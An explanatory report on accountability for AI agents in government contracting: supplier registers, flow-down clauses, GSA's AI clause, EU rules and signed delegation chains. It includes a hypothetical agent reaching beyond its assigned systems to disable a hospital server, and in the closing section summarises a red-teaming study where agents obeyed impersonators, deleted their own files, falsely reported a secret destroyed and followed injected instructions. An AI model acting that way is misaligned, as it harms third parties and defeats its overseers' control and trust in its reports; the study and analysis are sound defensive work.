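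Knowing who is in the chain is a more realistic aim than banning long chains. Ballard said that nothing in the regulations let the Army ban them, and that commercial builders in the United States use tiers of subcontractors too. Representative Tom Davis added that without such tiers, the government would have to hire every company itself and coordinate their work. An agency buying an AI agent would face much the same choice, and few could assemble the model, the tools and the night shift on their own.

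### The same problem across two wars

*Warlord, Inc.* (2010), a report by the majority staff of a House national security subcommittee, examined a $2.16 billion trucking contract that covered more than 70% of the supplies for US troops in Afghanistan. The eight prime contractors relied on Afghan trucking companies and on local armed groups, which charged for safe passage. The staff concluded that these payments were a significant potential source of money for the Taliban. Military officials knew little about what happened to the trucks between bases. Some of the prime contractors had told them about the payments, but nobody acted on the warnings.

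In its final report in August 2011, the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress created in 2008, estimated that waste and fraud had consumed between $31 billion and $60 billion of the roughly $206 billion spent on contracts and grants for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. That estimate covers all contracting, not just losses through hidden subcontractors. The commission also found that officials knew little about subcontractors, with whom the government had no contract. Experts in Afghanistan told the commission that extortion from American-funded construction and transport was the insurgents' second-largest source of income, after drugs.

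A client that uses AI agents should worry about information as much as money. An agent that patches software needs passwords and a map of the network, and both may pass through the computers of the company that hosts the model. If the client doesn't know which company that is, it doesn't know who could be holding its passwords.

### Claude and the raid on Caracas

The supplier's side of the problem became public in early 2026. In February, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January 3 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Anthropic declined to confirm whether Claude had been used in any particular operation, and the reporting did not establish what the model had done.

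An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software had played a part in the raid, in a way that suggested it might disapprove. Other reports described an Anthropic executive putting the question to a counterpart at Palantir. Anthropic said it had not talked to the Defense Department about Claude's use in specific operations, or raised concerns with its partners outside routine technical conversations. Both sides had an interest in their version, because the episode contributed to the dispute in which the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No public record of the conversation shows which account is correct.

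Accounts also differ on how much Anthropic could see. A person familiar with the matter told Fox News that the company could see both classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it complied with its policies. In the litigation that followed, an Anthropic executive said that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude. Both statements could be true if Anthropic received general information about usage but not the contents of requests. In that case, it would not necessarily know whether its model had helped with a particular raid.

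If the executive did ask Palantir, the question was natural, since Anthropic's contract was with Palantir and Anthropic may have had no other way to find out. But in the official's account, the question itself was a sign of disloyalty. A supplier that expects this reaction may prefer not to ask. Agreeing in advance on what to disclose would make such questions routine, although a military client would have good reasons to withhold the details of an operation.

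### Two existing registers

A register of the chain lists the companies, models and tools that can affect what an agent does, and shows who supplies whom. The US military already runs a related register that lists people, and the European Union has one for the financial sector that lists contracts.

The military database is called the Synchronized Predeployment and Operational Tracker. A contractor enters the employees it sends abroad with the forces and the contract each one works under, and must make its subcontractors do the same. The whole department adopted it only after Fallujah. With a complete entry for each of the four guards, the Army could have answered the question. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found the database incomplete, especially for staff hired locally. Contractors did not always enter people, and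 officials often had no independent count to check the entries against.

The European register comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must record its contracts for technology services. For services that support its critical or important functions, it must also record the subcontractors that effectively underpin those services. The direct supplier has rank one, its subcontractor rank two, and so on. Each subcontractor's entry also identifies the company that receives its service, so a supervisor can trace the chain. Firms report their registers to the authorities, which have used them to identify technology companies on which the whole sector depends and designated 19 as critical in November 2025.

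Good data was hard to get here too. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the errors were probably easy to correct. But these were regulated firms with compliance staff, so a small company that runs agents at night will need a much shorter form.

The European design suits AI agents better because it records the links between companies, but it was not made for a product that can gain new tools at any time. The American database suits them better in one respect, since it identifies whoever is actually doing the work. A register for agents needs both kinds of information.

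### What to record and who updates it

For each company, the register should give its legal name and registration number, what it supplies and to which company, whether it can change or stop the agent, and a contact who can be reached at any hour. For each model, it should name the developer, the exact version, where the model runs and who can update it. For each tool, it should name the maker, the systems the tool can reach and the account it uses to reach them. For each set of standing instructions, it should record who wrote them and when they last changed.

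A workable test for including a company on the list is whether it could alter the agent's behaviour, read its data or shut it down. Companies that could do none of these can be left off, because a register that traced every supplier back to the chip factory would be long and nobody would maintain it.

The list of companies can also leave out prices, which removes one objection to disclosure. The fear of losing the customer is harder to deal with, as Regency's position shows. An independent party could keep the names sealed unless there is an accident. That would help an investigator, but it would not warn a client beforehand that three of its suppliers depend on the same model. For work that can damage other people's systems, the client probably needs the names from the start.

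Whoever makes a change should record it before it takes effect. For example, the integrator records a new tool, and the operator records a new server. The prime contractor compiles the entries, but the client keeps its own copy. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Blackwater wrongly claimed during the Fallujah inquiry that some documents were classified and asked the Defense Department to classify others retroactively. A client with its own copy is less vulnerable to such tactics. The copy needs protection because an attacker could use it to choose which small supplier to break into first. It should name the accounts the agent uses but never contain the passwords.

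The most reliable way to find gaps is to have both parties to each link report it. If ESS had entered Fluor as its customer for the convoy and Fluor had not entered ESS as its supplier, the mismatch would have appeared before the trucks left. The client can also compare the register with records that suppliers did not write for it, such as bills and network logs. A payment to an unlisted company or a connection to an unlisted server means an entry is missing. Every branch should end with a company that confirms it relies on nobody else who meets the test. An entry that nobody has confirmed for, say, a month should count as unknown.

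### The register for the hospital example

If the federal agency had asked for a register a week before its agent disabled the hospital's booking server, the first version might have looked like this.

| Company | What it supplies, and to whom | Power over the agent | Who has confirmed the entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | Patched software, to the agency | Can order the operator to stop it | Agency and prime contractor | None found |
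| Operator | Night-time running of the agent, to the prime contractor | Can stop it | Prime contractor and operator | No telephone number for the night shift |
| Integrator | The agent and its tools, to the prime contractor | Can change it through updates | Prime contractor and integrator | One account works outside the assigned systems |
| Developer | The model, to the integrator | Can change the model or cut off access | Integrator only | Version entered as "latest" |
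| Hosting company | A rented server, to the operator | Can switch off the server | Nobody | Missing until the agency saw the operator's bills |

The hosting company is a sixth organisation, which the agency did not know about when it signed the contract. Its bill is small, but it matters because the hospital's engineers would find its server's address in their logs. Without this entry, the agency could receive a complaint about that address and not recognise it.

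The integrator's entry is the one that might have prevented the accident. A reviewer who saw that the agent's account worked outside its assigned systems could have asked the integrator to restrict the account. But the register helps only if someone reads it, and even direct warnings may achieve nothing, as the trucking contractors in Afghanistan found. The word "latest" in the developer's row is a smaller fault, which would make it harder for investigators to test the version that had been running that night.

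The hospital would not have access to any of this. Publishing the full register would expose the agency's defences, but the agency could publish a contact point and promise to tell anyone harmed by a listed server which companies were behind it. The hospital's engineers could then call with the address from their logs and get the names of all five companies the same day.

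## Writing duties that reach the subcontractors

A register shows the agency which companies are in the chain, but it doesn't require any of them to do anything. The agency has a contract only with the prime contractor, and that contract doesn't bind the other companies. For the operator or the developer to owe a duty, every contract between it and the agency has to include that duty. Clients usually arrange this with a flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors.

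### How a duty passes down the chain

Suppose the agency in the hospital example wants to be able to stop the agent at any hour. It puts two terms in the prime contract. The first requires any company that can stop the agent to do so within ten minutes of a call. The second requires the prime contractor to copy both terms into its contracts with the operator and the integrator. Those two companies must then copy both terms into their own contracts, the operator's with the hosting company and the integrator's with the developer.

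If the prime contractor copied only the ten-minute rule into its subcontracts, and not the requirement to pass it on, the duty would stop at the first tier of subcontractors. Federal purchasing rules have a stock phrase to prevent this. In 2008, nearly four years after the Fallujah ambush, Congress ordered a clause for armed contractors abroad. It requires contractors to include its substance in their subcontracts, "including this paragraph", so each subcontractor must pass the duty on as well.

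Enforcement goes back up one contract at a time, from the integrator's claim against a developer that ignores the call to the agency's claim against the prime contractor. But if the integrator left both terms out, perhaps because the developer's standard contract did not allow changes, the developer has promised neither, and nobody can hold it to the ten minutes, however carefully the agency drafted the prime contract. The agency can still sue the prime contractor over the missing terms, but it would have to prove its losses, and it probably has none until there is an accident.

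Under a rule from a 1963 case, American courts sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a contract with the government, but they have generally not done the same for subcontracts. This is why KBR could argue, after Fallujah, that the limits on weapons in its Army contract did not apply to its subcontractors.

A duty can also get weaker as it passes from one contract to the next. The prime contractor might promise to stop the agent within ten minutes, the integrator to "respond promptly", and the developer to use reasonable efforts during business hours. Every contract then has a clause about stopping the agent, so a reviewer who checks only for that clause would find nothing wrong.

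### Three versions of one federal clause

The most ambitious American attempt to write such duties for AI is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the prime contractor alone responsible for every "Service Provider's" adherence to the clause. It defined a service provider as any entity that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract. Many of the duties were addressed to "the Contractor and Service Provider", but they could not bind the service provider, which by definition had not signed the contract. The draft also did not require the prime contractor to copy the terms into its subcontracts,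 so it was not strictly a flow-down clause. The prime contractor had to either persuade service providers to comply or be held responsible when they did not.

GSA published a second draft on June 17. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains that this draft replaced the single category of service provider with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own supplementary clause for the prime contractor to pass down. The prime contractor had to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing the companies in these roles. It could show this by passing the requirements down or by getting a written statement from someone with authority at each company that the company had met them.

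The June draft also called for something close to a register, in which the prime contractor would disclose every model it used and every company in the four roles. If the contract set no deadline, the contractor had 120 days after starting work to make the disclosure. It also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing any of those companies. But the firm noted that some of them might have no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract.

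GSA issued the third version at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the codified rules until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. This version took effect on October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it drops the four role definitions and defines a "subcontractor" as any firm, at any tier below the prime contractor, that supplies goods or services for the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The prime contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for a model that processes such data. The clause therefore applies only to subcontractors that both handle the data and do AI work.

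### What the prime contractor still owes

The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but its responsibility for other companies is less clear than it was in March. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) presents this as stricter than the "due diligence" in the June draft. Wiley describes the new duty as using best efforts to conduct due diligence, which may be weaker than the June wording. If the developer never answered its questions, a contractor would have failed to exercise due diligence, but it could now cite its unanswered letters as evidence of best efforts. American courts disagree about how much "best efforts" requires, and some treat it as little different from reasonable efforts.

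A prime contractor can show that it complied by producing the flow-down clauses in its subcontracts, its subcontractors' statements and a record of its vetting. It must also give the government guidance and technical help when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. It is less clear what happens if a properly vetted subcontractor still breaks the clause. In ordinary federal contracting, the prime contractor is responsible to the government for work it has subcontracted, and an agency would probably argue that the same rule applies here.

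All three versions require the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse. In the two drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tested its agent might never have had to report anything. The developer is likely to know first, so this is the duty that most needs to reach the developer. Seven days is also a long time to wait for a report about a change to an agent. If the integrator's update had widened the patching agent's access on a Monday, the prime contractor could have complied by reporting it the following Monday, after the hospital's bookings had been down for most of the week.

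The clause now makes a narrow exception for open models. Prime contractors do not have to pass down the requirements on foreign ownership and control for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, parameters, code and training data. The exception does not cover "open-weight" models, which include many of the best-known downloadable models and whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. But a developer that only publishes its parameters never receives the government's data, so it is not a subcontractor under the new definition. In practice, the foreign-control rules would fall on whichever company runs the model.

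The exclusion of internal use exempts far more AI from the clause. The clause does not cover a contractor that uses a model to draft a report or check its own code, as long as the contractor neither delivers the tool to the government nor gives the government access to it. Will adds that the contracting officer can decide otherwise. The exclusion spares thousands of contractors from documenting their office software, but it makes coverage depend on whether the government is buying an AI system or work done with one.

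### The argument over who should carry the duties

Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the language includes changes that industry groups requested. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A company that publishes a model for anyone to download never sees an agency's files and cannot leak them. Its only contract with the model's users is a public licence, so a contractor has nobody to sign a flow-down clause. A rule that required the company's signature would exclude its model from federal work. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

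Contractors in the middle had a different complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that large model companies sell on standard terms that they will not negotiate, and do not write compliance statements for each customer's contract. A prime contractor may learn that a model has changed only from the developer's release notes. The June draft also made contractors liable for the cost of removing a system if they failed to correct a breach of its "unbiased AI principles". An integrator could have set up everything correctly and still have been liable for how the developer had trained the model. (The October version dropped most of that language.)

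These arguments are good for a clause meant to protect data but weaker for AI agents, because an agent can do serious damage without any data leaving the government's control. The integrator gave the patching agent a password with too much access before the agent had seen any of the agency's files. A developer can also release an update that makes an agent more reckless without reading anything its customers type.

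Together, industry's arguments also leave a gap in responsibility. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports Nvidia's view alongside that of Palantir, which told GSA it was irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it does not control. If both are right, then when a contractor runs a downloaded model on a commercial platform, the publisher is excused because it has no data and the platform company is excused because it has no control over the model. Nobody would be responsible for what the model does, although someone would still have to protect the agency's files.

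The coalition's most useful proposal was that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accepted. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small integrator, and a direct agreement would bind the developer even if every company in between forgot to pass the terms down. The approach would work less well for the integrators and operators that are too small and numerous for GSA to bargain with.

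### Which companies in the hospital example would be bound?

The agency's contract might not include the clause. According to Alston & Bird's description of the June draft, GSA intended the clause for its own government-wide contracts, but an agency can also buy through a contract of its own. Even under a GSA contract, the prime contractor could argue that the clause doesn't apply because the agency asked for patched software and the agent is an internal tool the contractor chose to use. The agency would reply that an agent working inside the agency's systems is not internal to the contractor. The agency's contracting officer could avoid this dispute by stating in the contract that the clause covers the agent.

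If the clause does apply, each version reaches a different set of companies.

| Company | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | Bound, and responsible for its AI suppliers | Bound | Bound |
| Operator | Prime contractor answers for it | Has its own clause, or gives a written statement | Bound, since it runs the agent and handles agency data |
| Integrator | Prime contractor answers for it | Has its own clause, or gives a written statement | Bound only if agency data reaches it |
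| Developer | Prime contractor answers for it | Has its own clause, or gives a written statement | Probably bound if it hosts the model, but not if others download and run it |
| Hosting company | Probably outside, since it supplies no AI system | Unclear | Handles the data, but probably does no AI work |

The integrator is the company most likely to have caused the accident, but the rules may have stopped covering it in October. If it sold the agent as finished software that sends nothing back, it never handles the agency's data. Many integrators do collect technical reports from the agents they sell, and these could fall under the new definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. A report listing which systems the agent patched, and when, would show an outsider where the agency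 had been vulnerable. If such reports count as government data, an integrator that receives them is probably bound by the rules, while a competitor that collects nothing, and so knows less about how its agent behaves, is not.

None of the versions would have protected the hospital very well, because the clause mainly protects the government's data, which doesn't include the hospital's booking records. The agency's most relevant power is its right to suspend the model at any time, which the October version no longer ties to performance problems. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the result as a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. That description is fair, but an agency that wants its contractors' agents to stay out of other people's servers will have to write that duty itself.

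### Two European rules

European law attaches some duties to companies in the chain even if their contracts don't mention them. Article 25 of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed purposes such as hiring or policing, or as safety parts of certain products. A company takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or adapts a system for a high-risk purpose. This applies to an integrator even if it did not train the model.

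Article 25 also deals with the integrator's difficulty in getting information. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, components or services for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier has to enable the provider to meet its duties, whereas a flow-down clause would make the supplier take on those duties itself. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. The Act therefore places obligations on model developers in cases where GSA's October clause may not.

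The rule covers the provider and its suppliers but does not require those suppliers to make similar agreements with their own suppliers. An amendment in force since July 2026 also gives the companies more time, postponing the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that patches office software is probably not high-risk anyway. If the hospital chain had served a European ministry, Article 25 would most likely have required nothing from the integrator or the developer.

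Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and comes closer to a complete flow-down. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor may not hire another processor without the controller's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each new subprocessor and give the controller a chance to object. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor by contract. If the subprocessor fails to meet them, the original processor remains "fully liable" to the controller.

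A processor in Europe therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it vetted the subprocessor carefully, as a prime contractor might under GSA's "best efforts" wording. Omitting the flow-down breaches the law, and a regulator can fine the company that left it out. The regulation also places some duties, such as security, directly on every processor. In an October 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that controllers should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor readily available, however long the chain, which amounts to keeping a register.

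The GDPR is also evidence that large model companies can accept terms passed down from their customers. Several of the leading developers publish data processing agreements for business customers, along with lists of their subprocessors. They wrote standard agreements instead of negotiating with each customer because European law gave so many customers the same need at once. A single American contractor doesn't have that kind of influence, but a federal requirement that applied to every agency might have a similar effect.

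Article 28 protects only personal data, though. In the European version of the hospital example, it would cover the names and login details of ministry staff that passed through the agent, but it would not make the prime contractor liable to the ministry for everything the operator's agent did to someone else's server.

### What contracts cannot settle

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts cannot replace public law as a way to govern AI. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic made the question urgent. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this language cannot forbid any lawful use, which conflicted with Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance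 and fully autonomous weapons.

The government had serious reasons for the policy. The armed forces already have to obey the law, and officials argued that elected leaders, Congress and the courts should decide what the law allows, without a private company adding more prohibitions. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency, because they cannot stop mid-operation to ask a supplier whether its usage policy covers what they are doing. A department that buys from several developers might otherwise find the same mission allowed with one model and forbidden with another.

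The policy's weakness is that a supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts limits that its customer, the department, can partly change. Congress has passed few statutes about military AI, and some of the existing limits are the department's own. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite.

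GSA's March draft contained a similar term. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft just after the government's break with Anthropic. The term would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The clause was meant to override conflicting commercial terms, but it could do so only between GSA and the prime contractor. If the developer's licence to the integrator forbade surveillance, the prime contractor would have promised the government something it had no right to provide. GSA dropped the term in June.

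Tillipman's argument applies to both sides of the dispute, since a developer's usage policy and an "any lawful use" clause are both contract terms. Two parties negotiate them, often out of public view, and can change them at the next renewal. The people the terms affect have no part in negotiating them and usually cannot enforce them. Decisions about surveillance and weapons need the public debate and permanence that legislation provides. Subcontracting strengthens the argument, because a statute binds the fifth company in a chain whether or not the other four pass it on.

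Contracts do take effect faster than legislation. GSA's clause took a little over seven months to get from first draft to effective date, while Article 25 will not apply to any high-risk system until more than three years after the AI Act became law. GSA's clause also received more public scrutiny than a private contract would. The agency took two rounds of comments, receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, and its definition of government usage context closely resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a listening session in July. She evidently thinks that contracts are worth improving, but she objects to using them to decide what an agency may do with AI, which is different from using them to require an operator to answer the telephone at night.

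### Terms for an integration contract

An integration contract is the agreement under which an integrator supplies a working agent. In the hospital example, the prime contractor signs it with the integrator. It is the last contract in that branch that the agency can easily influence before the developer's standard terms apply. The parties have to decide how the contract will handle several issues, and the cheapest option is often to leave an issue out.

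Contract drafters first have to decide which suppliers the duties will reach. GSA has tried selecting them by role and by data. For agents, the register's test makes more sense, because it is based on a company's power over the agent as well as its access to data. It would cover the integrator even if the integrator received no data.

The wording can pass down unchanged, or each company can meet a stated minimum in its own words. Identical wording prevents the gradual weakening described earlier, but a large developer will probably refuse it. The contract could instead allow the developer's standard documents if they cover a list of essential points, and require the integrator to report any that are missing. The prime contractor can then look for another developer, ask the agency to accept the gap in writing, or use a technical control instead. For example, if the developer won't promise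 to give notice of changes, the integrator can test the model every night for changed behaviour.

As under the GDPR, the contract can either require approval for each new supplier or allow new suppliers after notice. Approval is slower but suits an agent that holds passwords. If the agent can call on other AI services by itself, the contract needs to list the services it may use, since a person may not be available to approve a new one when the agent calls it.

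The contract should set the agent's access, rather than leaving it to the integrator. It can list the systems the agent may enter and forbid all others, or it can describe the job in general terms. A general description is more convenient, but it would have let the integrator argue that an account with access beyond the assigned systems was a reasonable way to do the work. The contract should also specify who can add a system to the list.

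If the parties keep to one version of the model and the agent, they know what they have tested and investigators can later run the same version, but any security flaws also remain. A sensible compromise would let the integrator make urgent repairs at once, with notice the same day, but require every other change to wait until the prime contractor has tested it. New tools and wider access should count as changes even if the model stays the same.

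The prime contractor also needs the integrator to share known failures, test results, the standing instructions given to the model, and whatever the developer has disclosed. It can ask for a right to inspect or settle for an independent auditor's report. Inspection reveals more, but a small prime contractor may not have anyone qualified to do it, and the integrator will want to protect its trade secrets. The integrator should also have to disclose the developer's usage policy before signing, so that the prime contractor does not promise the agency a use that the developer forbids.

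The agency can impose duties on the integrator through the prime contractor or through a short agreement directly with the integrator. Builders in Britain often sign such agreements, called collateral warranties, with a building's future owner or tenant, who would otherwise have no contract with them. In the hospital example, the integrator could promise the agency to stop the agent on request and limit the agent's access to the agreed list. The agency could then enforce those promises even if the prime contractor had forgotten to include the flow-down or gone out of business. Integrators will resist owing duties to two customers, so the agreement should cover only the few most important promises.

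The contract also has to set deadlines for reporting incidents and specify who indemnifies whom, and up to what amount. It also needs to cover the end of the job, when the integrator should cancel every account the agent used and return or delete the agency's data, but keep the logs for an agreed period. The logs may contain some of that data, so the contract should specify whether keeping the logs or removing the data takes priority.

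## Linking each action to whoever authorized it

A contract can limit the agent to a list of systems, but the prime contractor cannot enforce the limit without proof of which agent broke it, who started that agent and what they told it to do. The register shows only which companies could have affected the agent. An investigator also needs records from the night it happened to trace the damage at the hospital to a person.

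### What to record

The records in this table would connect most actions to a person, provided they share a run number and their clocks agree.

| Record | Entry for the night of the accident | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The one running copy, its account and its server | Operator |
| Delegation record | Who gave it authority, for what, with what limits and until when | Every company that passed authority on |
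| Model version | The exact version | Developer |
| Instructions | Each company's standing instructions and the night's task | Developer, integrator and operator |
| Tools used | Each command, with its time | Operator |
| Result | What changed on the machine | The machine's owner, here the hospital |

Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity in the log. If the operator runs thirty copies on one account, a log that gives only the account does not show which copy acted. The logged result of an action should come from the machine that the agent changed, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

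In Iraq and Afghanistan, a contracting officer signed a paper letter of authorisation for contractor employees who deployed with the forces, and guards needed separate written permission to carry weapons. A soldier at a gate could read the letter and turn its holder away. AI agents need authorisation records that a computer can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out three things an outsider should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action.

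### Signed delegation, step by step

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone alters the signed document, the check fails. In signed delegation, each company signs a grant of authority to the next, and each grant refers to the one before it. In the hospital example, the grants might look like this.

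| Grant | Signed by | Given to | What it allows | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency's contracting officer | Prime contractor | Read, patch and restart 40 agency servers | December 31 |
| 2 | Prime contractor's project manager | Operator | Read and patch 12 of the 40 | End of the month |
| 3 | Operator's shift manager | The running agent | Read and patch 3 of the 12 | 6 a.m. |

No company may pass on more authority than it received, so each grant may allow only actions that the previous grant also allows. An action is authorised only if all three grants allow it.

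Every set has to be checked because a company may break the rule. If every company followed it, the last set would be the smallest and checking that one would be enough. Suppose the shift manager's grant also allowed the agent to restart servers. The agency had allowed restarts, but the prime contractor had not passed that power on, so a restart would fail the check at grant 2.

The Army obtained contract interrogators for Abu Ghraib through the Interior Department, which placed the orders under a contract for information technology. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that orders of this kind went beyond the scope of the contract. Someone who had compared the orders with the contract would have seen the problem before the interrogators arrived.

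The hospital's booking server is in none of the three sets, so nobody in the chain authorised the agent to access it. The run number still leads to the shift manager, but grant 3 is good evidence that the manager did not order the intrusion. The agent could get in because the integrator's account also worked on systems outside the assigned ones. If the integrator also signed a record of what each account can reach, software could compare that record with the grants before every shift.

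A grant restrains an agent only where a machine checks commands against it. The agency's servers could reject commands that no grant covers, and so could a checkpoint on the operator's side that every command must pass through. The hospital's server was not part of the scheme, so it would not have checked for a grant.

If the prime contractor's grant is missing, the investigator can still go from the run number to grant 3 and the shift manager. But grant 3 refers to grant 2, which nobody can produce. The agency has grant 1, but that proves only that the prime contractor had authority over 40 servers, and it does not mention the operator. If the operator claims that the prime contractor told it to clean up any connected machine, and the prime contractor denies this, no document can settle the dispute. The investigator can trace the action only as far as the operator, which is probably the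 company least able to pay. The Army was in a similar position after Fallujah, when it had its own contracts but could not connect them to the guards.

One remedy is for each grant to carry signed copies of all earlier grants, so that the record of authorization stays complete even if a company loses a file. *AIP* (2026), a proposed agent identity protocol, chains credentials in this way when work passes through several agents. It criticises OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to another, because OAuth credentials contain no delegation chain and their holders cannot reduce the permissions in them before passing them on.

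### Where the rule is hard to apply

It is easy for a computer to check that 3 servers are a subset of 12, but harder to check whether "routine maintenance" includes switching a server off. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that deciding whether one scope is narrower than another still depends on the field of work, and that restricting which resources an agent can reach is easier than restricting everything it might do. Grants, like the integration contract, should therefore list systems and commands wherever possible.

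People often give agents authority without writing it down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces a credential or similar object, from implicit delegation, in which software infers authority from an instruction or a conversation. A shift manager who types "fix whatever is slowing the network" has delegated authority implicitly, and people could disagree about how much.

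Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. An agent allowed to read a password file and send email can email the passwords to an outsider using only permitted actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The survey also covers VERA, whose rules for withdrawing authority keep a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. This lets other customers keep using the agent, but an agency that had just cancelled its grant of authority would want proof that the remaining authority did not extend to its servers.

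### Work on standards

Agents connect to other software mainly through two protocols: the Model Context Protocol, which links an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with one another. According to *AIP*, when one agent hands a task to another, no mechanism checks the sender's authority, limits what the receiver can do or records the handover. The paper lists four drafts from early 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, but each draft covers only part of the problem.

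The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper presented the project as a way to find practical solutions with commercially available technology. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as adapting the systems that organisations already use to manage identity and access. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed the paper with a series of blog posts, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in late October. In November, NIST was still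 presenting the feedback and its next steps, so an agency signing a contract now has to choose its own format.

Companies are already selling controls for AI agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software restrictions on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring.

Even a complete chain of valid signatures leaves legal questions open. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted the authority. For example, the shift manager's key may be genuine even though the operator never allowed shift managers to sign grants. The paper proposes an independent registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person, with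 legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. It lists empirical validation among its open questions. A client could get part of the benefit now by recording in its own register who at each company may sign, and for what.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Without verified grants of authority, an agent has to infer from the conversation who may give it orders. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied the possible consequences in *Agents of Chaos* by giving six agents email accounts, file storage, shared chat channels and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often acting as "non-owners" with no authority over them.

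The agents carried out most of the non-owners' requests that did not look harmful. One non-owner claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. In another test, a researcher changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner. The agent refused him in the original channel because his permanent user ID did not match the owner's. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let him reassign administrative access.

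The deleted files included the agent's records of its dealings with people. An operator that keeps its only log where the agent can delete it may lose the log in the accident the operator needs to explain.

Two other cases affect how to keep records. In the first, a non-owner asked an agent to destroy a secret. The agent wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the agent's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. In the second, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document that he could edit. He later added harmful instructions, and the agent followed them. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The operator needs to save the text as it stood when the agent read it, because a log with only the link would lead an investigator to whatever the document said by then.

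Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. The agents had unusually wide permissions and ran on models from early 2026. The agents resisted some attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. A careful operator using current models would probably do better.

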